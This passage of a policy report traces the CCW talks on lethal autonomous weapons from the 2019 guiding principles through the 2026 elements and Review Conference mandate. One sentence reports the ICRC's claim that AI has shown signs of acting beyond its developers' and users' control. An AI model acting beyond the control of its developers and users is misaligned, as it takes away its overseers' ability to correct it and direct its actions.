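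The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the most specific account. It starts from the conclusions of the 2019 report, where states had agreed that "human judgement is essential" for lawful use. This wording is closer to a requirement than anything in principle (c), and "judgement" is the word that the United States preferred. The ICRC argues that people must make this judgement in the specific context of the attack. Because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular object it will strike, or the exact time and place, the user must assess every strike it could carry out when activating it, over the whole area and for as long as it is active.

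The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits. The weapon should attack only targets whose legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike, in practice objects that are military by nature, such as warships and military radars. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon could attack people without a significant risk of violations. It may be hard to distinguish, using a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to fire it. The ICRC also considers a weapon probably unlawful everywhere if it keeps learning during an attack and may then apply force in ways its user did not foresee.

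The invented munition could probably meet this standard over the sea. Over the town, the radar would still be a military object, but the commander would have to show in advance that no strike during the hour could cause excessive civilian harm. With the school nearby, that would be very hard unless the area were much smaller and the time much shorter.

Armed forces already accept many of these limits. According to the ICRC, they generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always under the supervision of a person who can intervene. The legal argument is more open to dispute because it depends on the view that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and the ICRC acknowledges that others disagree. The ICRC wants states to settle the limits in a treaty.

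## What did the November 2019 meeting decide, and what became of the principles?

The High Contracting Parties endorsed the eleven guiding principles in November 2019 and gave the GGE two more years to build on them. The principles never became legally binding. By 2026, delegates had included some of the principles' language in a longer list of "elements" for a future instrument, but states still disagreed about whether that instrument should be legally binding.

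### The chair's plan for 2020 and 2021

In the summary he issued on 8 November 2019, five days before the meeting, Gjorgjinski proposed that the GGE study the legal, technological and military aspects of LAWS in 2020 and turn to the normative and operational framework in 2021. He also wanted delegates to try to define the limits of acceptable autonomy, which principle (c) does not do.

On this timetable, delegates would have spent a year on narrower questions before returning to the argument over a treaty, and would have reached the framework in the year of the next Review Conference.

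Gjorgjinski asked states to keep the word "development" in the mandate, which delegates had failed to settle in August. A government that considers international humanitarian law sufficient can readily agree to clarify and consider a framework, because neither adds to the law, but "development" suggests that states might add to it.

### The November decisions

Gjorgjinski had left his post by the time the High Contracting Parties met from 13 to 15 November. According to the United Nations, he presented the GGE's report by video message, as outgoing chair and former chargé d'affaires. Thirty-seven states, the European Union, the ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots joined the debate on the report.

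States then negotiated the meeting's final report behind closed doors. Acheson (2019), in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*, called this unprecedented. Campaigners could not attend, and delegates crowded into small rooms without interpreters while the plenary hall was empty. Several governments objected to these arrangements.

The decisions on LAWS are in paragraph 31. States only took note of the GGE's report as a whole, which implies neither approval nor disapproval, but they endorsed the principles and attached them as an annex.

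Most states had wanted thirty meeting days over 2020 and 2021, and Russia had wanted twenty. They agreed on ten days in 2020 and ten to twenty in 2021, so either total was still possible. The 2020 meeting of the High Contracting Parties would decide the number for 2021, and the CCW would need enough money to pay for the sessions.

States kept the word "development" in the GGE's task, which was to agree recommendations for the "clarification, consideration and development" of parts of the normative and operational framework. The GGE was to draw on the principles, its earlier conclusions and its work on the legal, technological and military aspects. States did not adopt Gjorgjinski's division between the two years. They asked the GGE to examine all three aspects under every agenda item, taking ethics into account, and recommended that delegations bring experts in all three fields. They did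 not ask it to find the bounds of acceptable autonomy, but they allowed it to develop the principles further, so the list of eleven was not closed.

Jānis Kārkliņš, a Latvian ambassador, became chair for 2020.

Acheson reports that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found the GGE's goal convoluted and ambiguous. Treaty supporters could now propose new rules under the heading of "development", but under the consensus rule any state could still block them. Acheson contrasts this with the work on explosive weapons in towns and cities, which Austria and Ireland had taken outside the CCW. Ireland's first consultation on a political declaration was set for 18 November, three days after the CCW meeting ended.

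### Agreed, but not binding

The endorsement made the principles a political agreement. No government had to ratify them, and they gave no state a new legal duty. To create legal obligations under the CCW, states would have to adopt a protocol, and each government would then have to consent to be bound by it.

Some of the principles repeat duties that already bind states. Principle (e), for example, repeats the duty to review new weapons, and a party to Additional Protocol I that fails to do so breaks Article 36 regardless of the principle. But a state that neglects principle (g), on risk assessment, does not by itself break a treaty by doing so, and other governments can only remind it of the text it accepted.

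The eleven principles were particularly useful to France and Germany because the two countries had proposed a non-binding political declaration in 2018. They also led the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal network of states. On 26 September 2019, before the CCW states had endorsed the principles, foreign ministers from the Alliance backed them in a declaration in New York. The declaration gave the expert group's text ministerial support but no legal force. It also made it easier to treat the principles as an outcome in their own right, which ICRAC had warned against in August.

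### Gjorgjinski on treaties

Gjorgjinski later became a senior fellow at DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats, and gave an interview there about regulating autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2024) dates the interview to 7 May 2024, but he probably recorded it in 2021. He mentions reading the report and chair's summary of a UN working group on cybersecurity, which came out in March 2021, and speaks in the present tense of a parallel UN expert group that finished that May. The machine-made transcript garbles names and legal terms (Henry Dunant, a founder of the Red Cross, becomes "Ari de Nantes"), so individual words are unreliable, but the argument is clear.

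He reasoned that because the international system has no proper parliament, government or judiciary, states have to keep the peace by other means, such as agreed principles, political declarations, Security Council resolutions, treaties or further talks. A treaty is one of these means, and he advised people to relax a little about needing one. He cited "meaningful human control" as an attempt to build a norm through the GGE's deliberations.

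He also saw a danger in setting a norm before the technology has matured. In international law, a specific rule usually takes precedence over a general one. If states write a specific rule too early, it may miss some weapons or uses, and a government can then argue that anything the rule does not prohibit is legal. He called such gaps "gray zones" and feared they could lead to unplanned escalation.

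His warning is legally questionable, because a specific rule displaces a general one only where the two conflict. IHL would still cover a weapon that a new protocol failed to mention, as principle (a) confirms for LAWS, and the drafters could repeat this in the protocol. The warning is stronger as a political prediction, because a government whose weapon fell just outside a treaty's definition would have an excuse that it lacks today.

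Some of the gaps that worried him existed even without a new norm, and waiting for the technology to mature does not close them. The GGE deals only with conventional weapons, so it leaves out autonomy in nuclear forces. It also leaves out software agents that detect a cyberattack and strike back on their own, a subject he thought the UN's cybersecurity groups had barely touched.

### The case for a treaty

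The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a counterexample to the fear of acting too early. States adopted it before anyone had used the weapons in war, and 111 states had joined by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. But blinding lasers are a narrow category that states can define by purpose, while designers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. Gjorgjinski said disarmament treaties had needed a window of opportunity. For biological weapons, it opened when the major militaries decided they had little use for them. He also said autonomy attracts militaries, which suggests the same window is not open for LAWS.

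The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. This partly answers the worry about premature rules, because a ban on unpredictable weapons depends on how a weapon behaves rather than on any particular technology. In November 2026, the ICRC argued that a treaty had become urgent because AI had shown signs of acting beyond the control of its developers and users.

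That month, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating a protocol, instead of repeating the same discussions.

The United States had already taken the opposite view in a working paper of 4 November 2026. It argued that a non-binding instrument would be best because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Japan, in a statement to the UN in 2024, had preferred "effective rules" agreed by all the states concerned, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 points out that a protocol that Russia, North Korea and China did not join would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

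A treaty's supporters have to accept that drawback at the start. They can hope that a widely accepted ban will put pressure on the states outside it, but those states would have no legal obligation to comply. Every military power might accept a non-binding text, but it would create no legal obligations between them.

### From principles to elements

Kārkliņš began in 2020 by asking governments how they applied the eleven principles at home, and identified what their replies had in common. The pandemic reduced that year's programme to one week of talks in September. The GGE held three sessions in 2021, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, but the Review Conference that December did not agree to negotiate a treaty. In later talks, proposals still ranged from a binding instrument to no further legal measures. The four options of 2018 had become five, because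 some states now proposed to prohibit some weapons and regulate others on the basis of IHL.

In 2023, the High Contracting Parties gave the GGE a new task: to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. Delegates would write the contents first and leave the legal form for later. The new chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. A year later, more than 70 states supported negotiating on that basis.

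The principles remained among the GGE's starting points. Presenting the finished report in 2026, in den Bosch recalled that states had asked the GGE to build on its previous recommendations and conclusions, according to the United Nations (2026). Some of the principles' wording reappears in the drafts. In its March 2026 *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed a passage saying that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", wording that comes from principle (b). The next paragraph of the draft referred to a "chain of human command and control", a phrase from principle (d). The campaign added that such responsibility means little without meaningful human control.

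The GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The elements go further than the principles on several points:

| Subject | Principles of 2019 | Elements of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | Cannot pass to machines (b) | Cannot pass to machines |
| Command | Responsible human chain of command and control (d) | Responsible human command and control |
| Limits on use | None named; the human role depends on context and weapon (c) | Suitable limits on scale, types of target, duration and area |
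| Stopping the weapon | Not mentioned | Ability to stop or disable it where feasible |
| Bias | Not mentioned | Measures against biased data and AI models, and against people trusting the machine too much |

The commander using the invented munition over the town would now have an agreed list of things to limit, including the search area and flight time. The elements still do not specify how small the area or how short the time must be. They call for a way to call off the attack only where that is feasible, so they would not necessarily rule out the artillery munition that nobody can recall after firing.

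### "Control and human judgment"

The 2019 dispute over "human control" was still going on in September 2025, when delegates were debating the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The phrase combined the "judgment" that the United States preferred with the "control" that most states wanted, and "context-appropriate" repeated the main idea of principle (c).

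The United Nations' *Provisional agenda* (2026), which includes a transcript of the talks, records that by the last session the wording in paragraph 36 had become "control and human judgment", and that Greece accepted it. In this order, "human" describes only the judgement, so a state could read the phrase as requiring human judgement and some form of control without accepting the term "human control". This fits the complaint in 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean weekly, that the references to human control had dropped out of the UN text.

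According to the United Nations, Turkey put a still narrower reading on the record, holding that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing IHL. It also asked others not to read the report as limiting legitimate research and industry, or as requiring states to share source code or training data. That request is close to the concern behind principle (j), on peaceful uses of the technology.

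States later agreed on how to characterise LAWS, which they had been unable to do in 2019. They describe such a system as one that combines weapons and technological components and can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. 日本時事新聞 adds that this excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time. The exclusion allows the kind of gap Gjorgjinski had described, because a government could argue that an operator who approves a machine's suggestion has chosen the target.

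It is also unclear how much the category covers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) still described a "functionally integrated" combination, but the adopted version has components "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari argues that this could include a network whose sensors and software only sometimes feed a weapon. States might then have to conduct weapons reviews of equipment that nobody had thought of as a weapon. However, in den Bosch maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

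The ICRC complained that the GGE had done little more than confirm general principles of IHL, because it could not agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support, but the final text omitted it. Human Rights Watch also found, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), that the report failed to reflect all the progress in the talks, but considered the report enough to start negotiations.

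### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026, had to decide whether to start negotiations. The United States proposed a non-binding instrument, with a first version by the end of 2029. The group of seven that included Austria and Brazil wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the question, suggested a draft protocol in 2028, between those two dates (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

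In October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes by majority, had called on CCW states to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of the five opponents that belonged to the treaty could still stop the conference from starting negotiations.

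Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty gave way during the last night. They started with a mandate to negotiate a protocol, moved to an instrument with "binding and non-binding" parts that was presumed to be a protocol, and then gave up that presumption. At about two in the morning of 21 November, the text still had states "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of these words. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

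States accordingly asked the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument is to set out how IHL applies to LAWS and how states can implement it, and to consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. The GGE will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, when it will also recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. Like "development" in 2019, "instrument" is a word both sides could accept without agreeing on where it would lead. But the GGE now has to write an instrument, whereas in 2019 it only had to make recommendations.

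Reactions depended on which of these points people gave more weight. According to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called the mandate a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weak wording to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Løvold concluded that states serious about regulating these weapons would now have to do it outside the CCW.

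The conference also formally endorsed the elements of September 2026, which gives them the same kind of political standing that the principles received in 2019. The detailed account in 日本時事新聞 does not mention the principles, though the final document may still refer to them. Delegates will work from the elements when they meet on 1 March 2027 to begin drafting.
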